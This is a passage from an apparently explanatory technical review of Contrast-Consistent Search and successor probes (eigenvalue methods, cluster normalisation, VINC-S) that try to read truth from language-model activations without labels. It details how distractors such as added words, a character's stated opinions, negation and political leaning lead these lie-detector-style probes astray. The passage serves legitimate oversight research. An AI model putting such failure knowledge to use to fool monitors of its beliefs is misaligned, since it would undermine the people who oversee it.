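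This is only a tendency, as the last two rows show. Both have a variance of 1, so the principal-component probe ranks them equally. With the scores +0.5 and −0.5, a CCS probe would output about 0.62 and 0.38, for a loss of 0.14. With +10 and +9, it would output nearly 1 for both halves, for a loss of about 1. The variance of the difference can therefore be high along a direction with a high CCS loss.

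The algebra also leaves out the length of θ. Multiplying the weights in the fourth row by ten changes the scores to +5 and −5, the probabilities to 0.993 and 0.007, and the loss to less than 0.0001. A perfectly consistent direction with tiny variance can therefore reach almost zero loss if θ is long enough, so the preference for high variance must come partly from training. Gradient descent starts from small random weights, and they don't have to grow as much along a high-variance direction to produce confident outputs.

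### Taking the loss apart

Schouten and Bloem tested what each part of the loss contributes. They took activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, both at the answer word and at the full stop after it. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary CCS on all nine of their datasets, with the standard deviation across 30 seeds.

| Dataset | Accuracy at the answer word (%) | Accuracy at the full stop (%) |
|---|---|---|
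| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 0 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

They then trained probes at the answer word on the five datasets where CCS had worked well, using only one of the two terms. They used the symmetrical confidence term from the DeepMind paper.

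| Dataset | Both terms (%) | Confidence only (%) | Consistency only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The confidence term contributes much more to accuracy than the consistency term, although the method is named after consistency and Burns and colleagues introduced the confidence term mainly to rule out a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Dropping the confidence term lowered accuracy by 26 to 35 points, while dropping the consistency term lowered it by at most six.

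The confidence term must do more than prevent the trivial solution, in which the probe outputs 0.5 everywhere. A linear probe without a constant can reach that solution if its weights shrink to zero or point in a direction along which the training data do not vary. Such directions exist whenever there are fewer training texts than numbers in an activation. Schouten and Bloem prevented both by fixing the length of θ and removing the directions without variation, but the consistency-only probes still averaged only 58% to 74%.

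The confidence term also pulls the probe towards high variance. It approaches zero only as the scores move far from zero, which, for weights of a fixed length, means pointing θ along directions in which the activations are widely spread. To check this, Schouten and Bloem measured how much of each probe's direction lay within the first few principal components of the normalised activations themselves, rather than of the pair differences. On the film reviews, probes trained only for consistency had almost no overlap with these components, and CCS probes had more. Probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first component alone. Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.016.

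The CCS loss rewards confident outputs, which is also why a probe's outputs should not count as the model's degrees of belief. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that a probe can always lower its loss by moving its outputs from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01, whatever the model's uncertainty. Both pairs are perfectly consistent, but the confidence term falls from 0.16 to 0.0001.

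An earlier test on GPT-J also fits the variance explanation. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger added the same suffix, such as "That's right!", to every text. At the last layer, CCS became much less accurate, while a labelled probe did as well as before. The suffix never varied, so it gave the probe no new feature to follow. Truth was still readable but had apparently become less prominent. CCS did better with activations from eight layers earlier. If Chinchilla resembles GPT-J, measuring at the added word in the banana test should have mattered less at layer 30 than at the last layer.

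### Consistency relative to size

High variance helps CCS because consistency means little when all the scores are close to zero. Suppose every score along some direction is +0.01 or −0.01, and the signs in the two halves of a pair are unrelated. Every probability is then within 0.003 of 0.5, and every pair sums to within about 0.005 of one, so the consistency term is almost zero even though the direction contains no contrast. The confidence term penalises such directions, but it also favours large features over small ones that may be just as consistent.

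Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to the size of the scores. One of their two versions looks for the direction with the lowest ratio

E[(s⁺ + s⁻)²] / (E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²])

The ratio is 0 if the two scores in every pair are exactly opposite, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are identical. It is 0 for the scores +0.5 and −0.5, 1 for the tiny unrelated scores, and 1.99 for +10 and +9.

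The other version uses a difference instead of a ratio, subtracting E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] from the variance of s⁺ − s⁻. By the identity above, this leaves −2E[s⁺s⁻], so the method keeps the consistency part of the variance and discards the confidence part. It still somewhat favours large features, because doubling both scores makes −2E[s⁺s⁻] four times as large.

Either version turns the search into an eigenvalue problem. If X₊ and X₋ are tables with one normalised activation per row, for the two halves of the pairs, the difference version solves

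−(X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊) θ = μθ

An eigenvector θ is a direction that the matrix on the left stretches or flips without turning, and its eigenvalue μ is the amount of stretching. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the unit-length direction with the greatest consistency part. A computer can calculate it directly, without a random starting point or gradient descent. The same calculation returns the other eigenvectors in order of eigenvalue.

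In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues had earlier replaced the CCS loss with one based on the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its halves. At one setting of the balance between these two terms, their probe had weights very similar to those of CCS. It seemed more accurate at a different setting, which suggests that the balance implied by the original loss is not the best one.

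### What a fixed answer repairs

The eigenvalue methods match CCS almost exactly on the datasets where CCS is stable. Where it is not, they mostly fall between its worst and best seeds. These are some of the results at the full stop:

| Dataset | CCS, worst to best seed (%) | Principal-component probe (%) | Difference version (%) | Ratio version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92–92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
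| Cities | 98–99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 92–93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| EntailmentBank | 48–94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI | 81–93 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| RTE | 45–68 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

On EntailmentBank, CCS can produce anything from a useless probe to an excellent one depending on the seed, while the eigenvalue methods always produce a good one. On SNLI at the answer word, however, the median CCS seed reached 86%, compared with 82% for the difference version of the eigenvalue method and 73% for the ratio version.

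The first three rows are also the best evidence that CCS does more than follow the greatest variance. In those rows, CCS scored above 90% with every seed, while the principal-component probe was close to chance. Truth lay along the second principal component of the pair differences for cities and Amazon reviews, and along the fourth for comparisons, so CCS found it even though other directions had more variance. Schouten and Bloem suspect that the leading component in these cases simply had high variance overall, which in terms of the identity means a large confidence part with little consistency.

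Emmons's observation holds less well at the full stop than at the answer word, where the principal-component probe scored 99% on cities and 94% on Amazon reviews, the same as CCS. Burns and colleagues also measured at the answer word, where truth is more often the largest difference between the halves of a pair. Consistency can matter, but the consistency condition does not steer CCS away from the largest difference within pairs when that difference is also consistent, as is likely for the answer word combined with Alice's view.

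### Several contrasts in one dataset

The eigenvalues can show why some datasets produce unstable probes. If the pairs differ in only one consistent way, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for Amazon reviews. On SNLI, the eigenvalues were much closer together. In general, the variance was spread more evenly across directions on exactly the datasets where CCS depended on the seed. Those datasets had failed to isolate a single feature, so different starting points could lead CCS to different features.

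Two eigenvalues stood out in COPA, the causal-reasoning set. Each COPA question describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects, and the two halves of the pair end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores on the first eigenvector and found that it separated unpleasant answers from pleasant ones. For a question about why a shirt had shrunk, the text that chose "I poured bleach on it" scored 1.69, and the one that chose "I put it in the dryer" scored −2.16. For a question about a host who had served dinner, the text in which the guests went hungry scored 3.23, and the one in which they were gracious scored −2.25. Questions with two neutral answers had scores near zero.

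Sentiment is a naturally occurring counterpart to the DeepMind distractors. Like "Banana", it forms a product with the answer word, because the worse outcome is sometimes choice 1 and sometimes choice 2. The first eigenvector classified COPA with 53% accuracy, close to chance. The second reached 70%, slightly above the best CCS seed's 68%.

A user could inspect the eigenvalues without labels and see that a dataset contains several contrasts, but not which one is truth. Schouten and Bloem recognised sentiment by reading examples, but they needed the correct answers to learn that the second eigenvector was better. Reading examples would help less with a feature such as "most people would call this true", whose extreme examples would look much like those of truth.

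A single dominant eigenvalue does not guarantee that the probe has found the truth either. In the Alice experiment on Chinchilla, the CCS seeds already largely agreed on her opinion, so removing the dependence on seeds would not have helped. If Alice's view and truth both produced perfectly opposite scores, both directions and every mixture of them would have a ratio of zero, so the ratio version would have no basis for choosing among them. The difference version would again favor the larger, more salient feature.

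### Twenty accurate probes

Even without a planted distractor, the CCS loss does not single out one direction. Roger trained twenty probes in sequence, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a labelled probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty probes. For UnifiedQA probes trained on all the datasets together, the first reached 92% and the second 91%.

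Roger concluded that CCS finds one of many truth-like directions. Combinations of the twenty directions often worked as well, so he estimated that identifying the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of extra information, enough to choose among about a million possibilities. Burns had expected a small number of bits to be enough.

Burns replied that the number of directions matters less than whether they classify texts differently. If the true and false texts form two well-separated groups in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes can separate them. Roger himself gave a simple example in which every true text sits at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate then classifies the texts perfectly and is at right angles to all the others, but there is still only one feature.

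Another of Roger's results supports this reply. When he removed the single direction that joins the average true text to the average false one, the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes fell to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that the models had, in effect, one truth-like feature. Each of the twenty probes would then capture part of that feature.

Burns's reading seems the more natural one for these data, but probes this accurate would have to agree on most questions even if they represented different things. Two probes that are each right 91% of the time can disagree on at most 18% of questions, because they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Probes for "true" and for "a human would call this true" would also agree almost always on easy questions. Showing that accurate probes represent different things requires texts for which those things give different answers, such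 as the reviews with Alice's opinion.

### A low loss at chance accuracy

Levinstein and Herrmann found a more serious failure when they paired sentences with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They used scientific facts and statements about companies, with activations from three late layers of LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta. The last two columns give the probe's average output for affirmative and negated sentences.

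| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The losses were far below the 0.20 that a constant answer can achieve, yet the probes were hardly better than guessing. In layers 56 and 60, they detected negation. They labelled nearly every affirmative sentence true and nearly every negated one false, although only about half of each were true. In layer 52, they reached a low loss in some other way that was also unrelated to truth. The DeepMind theorems show that a low loss is possible for any labelling, and here training produced low-loss probes that barely distinguished true sentences from false ones.

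Normalisation largely prevents a linear probe from detecting negation. It gives the probe's scores the same average for affirmative and negated sentences, so the probe cannot put all of one kind above zero and all of the other below. But the probes in the table had a hidden layer of 100 neurons, which lets them use patterns that subtracting averages and rescaling do not remove. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the linear probes in the other studies. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar accuracies, between 50% and 57%, for the other set-ups they tried, but they give detailed figures only for the one in the table.

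The model may also have been part of the cause. Labelled probes trained on affirmative sentences about other topics classified the scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy, but scored only 37% to 41% on negated versions of them. Adding the affirmative facts and the negated company statements to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%. CCS may have had no usable truth direction to find, since even training with labels did not produce a probe that handles negation. Some models do seem to have such a direction. When Schouten and Bloem applied their method to affirmative and negated statements about cities in Llama-2-7B, the first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second tracked whether the statement would be true with any negation removed, and the third tracked whether it was negated.

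Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better normalisation would solve the underlying problem. For any property P, the probability that a sentence is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals one. "True and commonly believed" therefore satisfies the same law as "true". Requiring the other laws of probability to hold as well would exclude some properties, but many would remain.

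A CCS probe applies one rule to both halves of a pair, so their example of a probe for statements that are both true and commonly believed would have trouble with true facts that few people know. Neither such a fact nor its negation has both properties, so the probe would output 0 for both and be penalised for inconsistency. It could have a low loss only on data with few such facts. Another of their examples, "believed by most people", avoids this problem. Where most people have a view, they accept either the statement or its negation and reject the other, so a probe for popular belief could be perfectly consistent and confident even where most people are wrong.

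## Repeating the tests on newer models and removing the distractors

Most of the DeepMind evidence came from Chinchilla-70B, which the company never released, so outside researchers could not check it directly. Laurito and colleagues repeated all four kinds of experiment on open models and tested a fix they call cluster normalisation. They published the results in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Their main model was Mistral-7B, and they ran some of the tests on Phi-2, Phi-3, Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. These models have about 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than Chinchilla's 70 billion.

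Like the DeepMind team, they used one prompt template per dataset and trained 50 CCS probes in each experiment. For Mistral-7B, they took activations from layer 24, three quarters of the way through the network. They trained the probes on 70% of the questions and tested them on the other 30%.

### Normalising one cluster at a time

Ordinary normalisation removes the answer word but leaves its product with any feature that varies between questions. Laurito and colleagues therefore sort the questions into groups before they normalise:

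1. Record the activations for both halves of each contrast pair, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).
2. Average the two halves to get one vector per question, ½ (φ(x⁺) + φ(x⁻)).
3. Sort these averages into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for regions where many points lie close together.
4. Within each cluster, subtract the cluster's own x⁺ average from its x⁺ activations and its own x⁻ average from its x⁻ activations, then rescale.
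5. Train a CCS or principal-component probe on the result.
6. Test the probe on new questions with ordinary normalisation.

HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data. This is useful here because someone who doesn't know what the distractors are can't say how many groups they create.

Step 2 averages the two halves of each pair to keep truth out of the clustering. In the notation for the banana test, averaging cancels the answer word (L), its product with the added word (L·W), and its product with the correct answer (L·A), which is truth. Only the added word (W) remains, so the clusters can form around "Banana" and "Shed" but not around which half of a pair is true.

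W is always +1 in the "Banana" cluster, so L·W equals L there. In the "Shed" cluster it equals −L. Within each cluster, L·W has one value for every x⁺ and the opposite value for every x⁻, so subtracting the cluster averages removes it. L·A remains as long as each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews.

Suppose the answer word adds 5L to some number in the activations, its product with the added word adds 2L·W, and truth adds L·A. The two halves of a pair then differ by 10 + 4W + 2A.

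| Added word | Correct answer | Raw difference | After ordinary normalisation | After cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| Banana | negative | 12 | 2 | −2 |
| Shed | positive | 8 | −2 | 2 |
| Shed | negative | 4 | −6 | −2 |

With ordinary normalisation, the sign of the difference depends on the added word. With cluster normalisation, it depends on the correct answer.

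Step 6 makes the test harder than the table suggests. A new question may not belong to any of the clusters found in training, so Laurito and colleagues wanted a direction that also works on unclustered activations. But ordinary normalisation leaves L·W in the test data, so a probe that relied on the single number in the table would follow the added word again. To do well, a probe must use a direction along which activations vary with truth but little with L·W.

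The principal-component probe should find one if the product has a direction of its own, because it gives no weight to a direction along which the training data doesn't vary. CCS starts from random weights, and with the product gone from the training data, training doesn't change its weight on that direction. CCS may therefore stay slightly sensitive to the added word.

### Random words on Mistral-7B

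For the first test, Laurito and colleagues drew pairs of words at random from a word list instead of using only "Banana" and "Shed". The table gives average accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews for this test and the one with Alice's stated opinion.

| Method | Random words (%) | Alice's stated opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77 | 77 |
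| Principal-component probe | 51 | 68 |
| Principal-component probe with cluster normalisation | 81 | 69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94 | 85 |

The random-word result replicated clearly. With ordinary normalisation, every CCS probe classified sentiment at chance but accurately distinguished the added words. On Chinchilla, only some seeds had produced probes that distinguished them.

The 94% for logistic regression also shows that the sentiment can be read at the added word, because this labelled probe on Mistral-7B was tested there on reviews it had not seen in training. Cluster normalisation then recovered much of the lost accuracy with the measurement still taken at that word, so the distractor must have caused a large part of the loss.

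Cluster normalisation closed about 60% of the gap between CCS and the labelled probe, and about 70% of the gap for the principal-component probe. Some of the remaining gap may come from the three-way product L·A·W. This product equals truth in the "Banana" cluster and the opposite of truth in the "Shed" cluster, so it averages zero in each, and subtracting each cluster's mean does not remove it. Laurito and colleagues don't measure how much of the remaining gap it explains. Badly drawn clusters would also lower the accuracy.

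They repeated the random-word test on the other five models, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network and at the last layer. Cluster normalisation usually did better than ordinary normalisation, and its average result across the six models was better at all four depths.

### A weaker pull from Alice's opinion

The experiment with Alice's stated opinion replicated only in part, and the paper gives two accounts of the Mistral-7B result that are hard to reconcile. It first reports that her opinion "causes the majority of our CCS probes to achieve random accuracy", but a few lines later that "only a few CCS probes are influenced" by it.

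The average of 56% supports the first description. If every probe either matched the labelled probe's 85% or scored 50%, only about one in six could have matched it. Both descriptions can be true if "influenced" means that a probe gave Alice's opinion as its answer. Most probes would then have tracked neither Alice's opinion nor the sentiment. CCS would still have failed, but in a different way than on Chinchilla, where the probes predicted her opinion accurately.

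This reading makes the success of cluster normalisation harder to explain. Laurito and colleagues attribute the rise from 56% to 77% to removing Alice's opinion, yet few probes seem to have tracked it. The principal-component probe scored 68% with ordinary normalisation, so her opinion cannot have dominated the differences between the halves, and removing the supposed distractor raised its score by only one point. Perhaps the clusters captured some other property of the reviews. A simple check would be to count how many pairs in each cluster shared the same opinion from Alice.

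On the other models, Laurito and colleagues found that Alice's opinion often did distract the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Cluster normalisation again tended to help, but by less than it had with random words. The exception was Phi-2, whose probes did worse with cluster normalisation than without it. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Phi-2 may be less capable than the others, but their own figures don't support this very well. When they asked the models directly for the sentiment, using the plain prompt from the random-word test, Phi-2 was right 84% of the time, compared with 51% for both Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

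The models' direct answers also help show whether the probes merely detect the word the model expects next. A model that always copied Alice would be right half the time. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 68% to 59% when the prompt included her opinion, which is roughly the accuracy it would have if it copied her on half the reviews and answered the rest as before. Phi-2's accuracy rose from 54% to 68%. Llama-3-8B's changed by one point, so it had not started copying her much, and neither had Phi-3. Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B were at chance with both prompts, so their accuracy doesn't show whether they copied her.

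### No sign of the anti-capitalist in the probes

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of three models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate on companies and on other topics, with either prompt. A probe that followed Alice's opinion would have scored near zero on companies, but the few inaccurate probes scored near chance. The principal-component probe got essentially every question right with the anti-capitalist prompt. The activations separated cleanly by which choice was correct along the direction of greatest variance.

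The prompt did affect what the models answered:

| Model | Companies, control (%) | Companies, anti-capitalist (%) | Other topics, control (%) | Other topics, anti-capitalist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 39 | 98 | 62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97 | 17 | 98 | 53 |
| Phi-2 | 98 | 39 | 94 | 90 |
| A perfect imitation of Alice | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

None of the models imitated Alice exactly. Llama-3-8B gave the wrong answer on 83% of the companies, but also on 47% of the other topics, as though it had learned that Alice makes mistakes but not which topics she gets wrong. Phi-2 distinguished the two kinds of topic better, but still named the company 39% of the time.

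Laurito and colleagues think model size most likely explains the different result, because a model as small as Mistral-7B may not represent Alice's answers as cleanly as the correct choice. The imprecise imitation in the table fits this explanation. But size can't fully explain the result, since the models had picked up enough of her habit to change most of their answers about companies. Where the probe reads the activations might matter too. A model has to predict Alice's choice before the number appears in the text, but the probe reads at the end of the text, after the number, when the prediction may be less useful to the model.

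Including the two earlier failures on the T5 models, the result has appeared in one of six models, Chinchilla. Model size could explain this, but that is a guess because nobody has published the same test on another model as large.

### CommonClaim under three prompts

The fourth experiment compared the default, literal and professor prompts. Laurito and colleagues replaced TruthfulQA with CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements that includes many common misconceptions, because they had read through TruthfulQA and found numerous ambiguous questions. When they ran TruthfulQA anyway, accuracy varied so much between probes that they drew no conclusion from it. These are the results for CommonClaim on Mistral-7B:

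| Method | Default (%) | Literal (%) | Professor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 72 | 71 | 65 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 65 | 74 | 76 |
| Principal-component probe | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Principal-component probe with cluster normalisation | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The probes were also sensitive to the prompt on a different model and dataset. The instruction to read each claim literally raised the principal-component probe's score by 13 points, and naming Professor Smith added nothing further. For CCS, naming him added another three points.

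The last row helps answer a question the DeepMind results left open, which is whether the instruction makes truth easier to read from the activations or only makes it more prominent. The labelled probe scored 81% with all three prompts, so truth was equally readable each time, and the instruction changed only how well a method without labels could find it. In plots of the activations, true and false statements lined up slightly better with the direction of greatest variance under the two longer prompts, which is consistent with this interpretation. Laurito and colleagues interpret the result differently, writing that the knowledge feature "itself exhibits different qualities due to the prompt". If that were the main effect, one would expect the labelled probe's score to change as well.

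The first row weakens the argument that the instruction helps the probe by making the model evaluate the claim more carefully, because neither prompt seems to reliably improve the models' own answers. Mistral-7B's answers got seven points worse with the professor prompt, while every label-free probe improved. Llama-3-8B's answers went from 69% to 64% with the literal prompt and to 72% with the professor prompt. Phi-2's went from 54% to 59% with the literal prompt and stayed at 54% with the professor prompt.

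Cluster normalisation changed no score in the table by more than a point. The paper's explanation is that CommonClaim has no distracting features to remove. But something must have misled the probes under the default prompt, because they scored 66% on activations from which a probe trained with labels could get 81%. More likely, CommonClaim has distractors that don't sort the questions into clusters.

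### What clustering can miss

"Banana" and "Shed" are ideal for this method because each word clearly marks half of the dataset. A graded feature would be harder to isolate. In COPA, for example, the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant answers can spread the questions along a line, with no gap where a clustering algorithm could divide them. Canavan and colleagues mention cluster normalisation as an earlier remedy, but they still treated salient distractors as an unsolved problem in 2026.

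The method can also remove truth itself. Laurito and colleagues describe the clustering as "effectively blind" to truth, which is correct for L·A because it cancels when the two halves of a pair are averaged, but the correct answer, A, remains. In the film-review data, A is the sentiment of the review, which is the same in both halves. If the clusters formed around sentiment, every review in a cluster would have the same correct answer, so L·A would equal L in one cluster and −L in the other. The normalisation would delete it just as it deletes L·W.

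This evidently did not happen on a large scale in Mistral-7B, where accuracy rose to about 80%. A similar problem can arise by chance in very small clusters. The researchers allowed clusters as small as five questions, and five randomly chosen reviews will all have the same sentiment about 6% of the time. Laurito and colleagues list as a limitation the assumption that the pair average contains no information about truth. They say it seems to hold in practice but may need further study. It would be most doubtful for a dataset where the right answer is obvious from the question and the model has worked it out before the answer word appears.

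Some distractors would remain even with perfect clustering. Suppose that, in the test with the anti-capitalist Alice, the clusters separated texts about companies from all the others. Alice would give the wrong answer for every text in the first cluster and the correct answer for every text in the second. Her answers would average zero in both clusters if each choice were correct equally often, so subtracting the averages would not remove the distractor. Laurito and colleagues could not try their method on this distractor because their probes never recovered Alice's opinion, but the algebra suggests that it would not have helped. The same applies to any character whose beliefs depend on the facts but differ from them systematically.

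A context that is identical for every question creates no clusters. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* gives an extreme example with Gemma 3 27B, a newer and larger model from Google. The researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and included two example questions with reversed answers. A direction they had found with labels, which had separated true from false answers to science questions, then ranked the false ones higher. CCS performed above chance without a conversation, but in their longer conversations it was usually below chance on questions related to the conversation's topic.

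Laurito and colleagues claim that cluster normalisation helps a probe find the intended feature when an unrelated one is more prominent. The random-word results support this claim well, but the stated-opinion results support it less clearly. Laurito and colleagues also say that the method does not distinguish a model's knowledge from the knowledge it represents a character as having.

### Rewarding agreement between paraphrases

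Another proposed repair uses the fact that rewording a statement does not change whether it is true. EleutherAI began work on this idea in the spring of 2023 as a follow-up to CCS, and later published the method as VINC-S, which stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision.

VINC-S starts from several phrasings of each question. It looks for the unit-length direction w that maximises

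wᵀ (α A_conf + β A_inv + γ A_cons + σ A_sup) w

The confidence part, A_conf, and the consistency part, A_cons, are the two halves of the variance that the principal-component probe maximises, computed here after averaging each question's phrasings. The invariance part, A_inv, penalises a direction when different phrasings of the same text get different scores. The optional supervised part, A_sup, rewards a direction that separates the average true statement from the average false one in a small labelled set. The researcher chooses the four weights α, β, γ and σ. As in the later method of Schouten and Bloem, the solution is an eigenvector, so it doesn't depend on a random seed.

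In principle this should help against features of the template. Suppose a dataset uses two templates, and one feature, the product of template and answer word, scores +2 for a text in one template and −2 for the same text in the other. The feature averages to zero across the two templates, and its variance between them is 4, which A_inv penalises. Truth incurs no penalty because it scores the same in both. EleutherAI also erases linear information about which template produced each activation.

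Averaging does not shrink a distractor that is the same in every phrasing of a question, and A_inv does not penalise it. For example, if every phrasing of a review ends in "Banana", or reports the same opinion from Alice, the distractor has the same score in all of them. EleutherAI did not test VINC-S on the random-word or Alice prompts, so this is a prediction from the formula. A researcher could vary the added word between phrasings of the same review, but only after noticing that the word might be a problem.

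EleutherAI ran its tests on the quirky models of Mallen and Belrose, which make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. It trained probes on easier questions in prompts where the model answers truthfully, and tested them on harder questions in prompts with "Bob". The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. With one of the two sets of templates, and averaged over all layers, the best versions of VINC-S scored 0.648, a probe that used only the supervised part scored 0.63, and one with equal weights on confidence and consistency scored 0.611.

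These differences are small, and EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". It says paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". The researchers had regarded the variance part as unprincipled, but it helped more than they expected. The consistency part made results worse when they averaged over all layers, and the best versions left it out. This agrees with Schouten and Bloem's finding that confidence contributes more to CCS than consistency does, though the tests are quite different.

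All the methods may have performed worse because the researchers read the activations after adding an answer to the prompt, whereas the quirky models had been trained to produce an answer at that point, not process one. EleutherAI also cites a 2023 study by Burns and co-authors on training strong models with labels from weaker ones, which found no benefit from paraphrase invariance. It still thinks the idea is worth trying again with more capable models, which are more likely to treat two phrasings of a claim as the same claim.

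## Tests with maths solutions, political statements and online comments

Real datasets don't have words like "Banana" added to their examples, and most of the failures so far involved probes trained on contrast pairs. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues therefore tested a wider range of methods on maths problems, political statements and comments from news sites. For the tests with distractors, they used the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained on instructions or human ratings. The model had to judge each statement without first writing out any reasoning.

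### From prompting to ensembles of probes

The tests imitate the position of someone who has hard questions without labels and easier questions with labels.

| Method | How it scores a statement | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | How much likelier "True" is than "False" as the model's next word | None |
| Random few-shot prompting | The same, after examples with random labels | None |
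| Bootstrapped prompting | The same, after examples that the model labelled itself | None |
| Random probe | A random direction in the activations | None |
| CCS and the principal-component probe | A direction learned from contrast pairs | None |
| Easy-data probe | A direction learned from simple number comparisons | Easy questions |
| CCS with easy data | A direction that lowers the CCS loss and the error on easy questions together | Easy questions |
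| Ensembles | A weighted sum of many probes | None, or easy questions |
| Supervised probe and prompting with correct examples | Upper limits for comparison | Hard questions |

In bootstrapped prompting, the model first labels some questions without examples. Those labels then go into a new prompt as examples, the model labels the questions again, and the process repeats. The procedure does not use activations or contrast pairs.

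The ensembles combine 128 or 256 probes, which are either random or the leading principal components.

One way to set the weights is by consensus. The researchers add the probes one at a time and reverse any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on at least half of the examples. This stops probes from cancelling one another just because their signs are arbitrary. But if most of the probes partly track the same distractor, the consensus will track it too.

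The other way uses the easy labels. If a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one with probability a, its weight is proportional to

e^((a − 0.5)/0.1)

A probe with a = 0.9 on the easy questions therefore gets about 55 times the weight of a useless one with a = 0.5. But if an ensemble of 128 has only one such probe, the 127 useless ones would still get about 70% of the total weight.

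### A professor's answer to a maths problem

GSM8K is a set of school maths problems in words. For each one, Canavan and colleagues showed the model a correct and an incorrect solution, with the claim that the first was more correct than the second. The prompt ends with "I think this claim is", and the halves of the contrast pair add "True" and "False". The researchers then chose one of the two solutions at random and made it stand out in one of three ways:

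| Distractor | Change to the prompt | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | A professor gives the same final number as the chosen solution | Falls by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The chosen solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stays within 5 points |
| Tense | The chosen solution is in the past or future tense | Stays within 2 points |

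The endorsement is "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is" followed by the number. It is a milder version of the Alice prompt that Farquhar and colleagues used in 2023, because it gives the opinion once and doesn't claim that everyone copies the professor.

A method can lose ten points of accuracy and still track the truth on most problems. Suppose a method is normally right 85% of the time, but now follows the professor on a share f of the problems, where it is right half the time. Its accuracy is then 0.85(1 − f) + 0.5f, which is 0.75 when f is about 0.29. It would therefore follow the professor on fewer than a third of the problems, while the probes on Chinchilla followed Alice almost entirely. Some methods may have lost much more than ten points, so this is only a lower bound on the effect.

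Canavan and colleagues suggest that the endorsement lowers accuracy more than punctuation or tense does because it is more salient to the model. They call this a hypothesis, and they didn't measure salience separately from the effect on accuracy, so the ranking by salience comes from the same drops in accuracy that it is supposed to explain. For the probes, one could easily measure salience by projecting the normalised pair differences onto the direction that separates the marked solutions from the others, and comparing the variance with that along the truth direction.

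The three features also differ in whether they are evidence about the answer. In ordinary text, a professor's answer to a school maths problem is good evidence, unlike an exclamation mark. A model that can't solve the problem without writing down its steps might reasonably treat the professor's number as the best evidence available, since it has no information that the researchers picked the number by coin toss. If so, the endorsement may have changed the model's own estimate of which solution is right, and a probe that follows the professor may be detecting that estimate correctly. This objection is weaker for Alice the film expert, since a model can assess a film review from its text.

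### Political statements

LIAR is a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In the version that Canavan and colleagues used, each statement has labels for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. Political leaning is the distractor, and it is a property of the statements themselves rather than something inserted.

The researchers gave the model the same statements twice, once with the claim that the statement is "politically left-wing" and once with the claim that it is "factually correct". When the claim was about political leaning, all the methods agreed more with the leaning labels than with the correctness labels, as they should. When the claim was about correctness, all the methods except the ensembles of principal-component probes still agreed more with the leaning labels.

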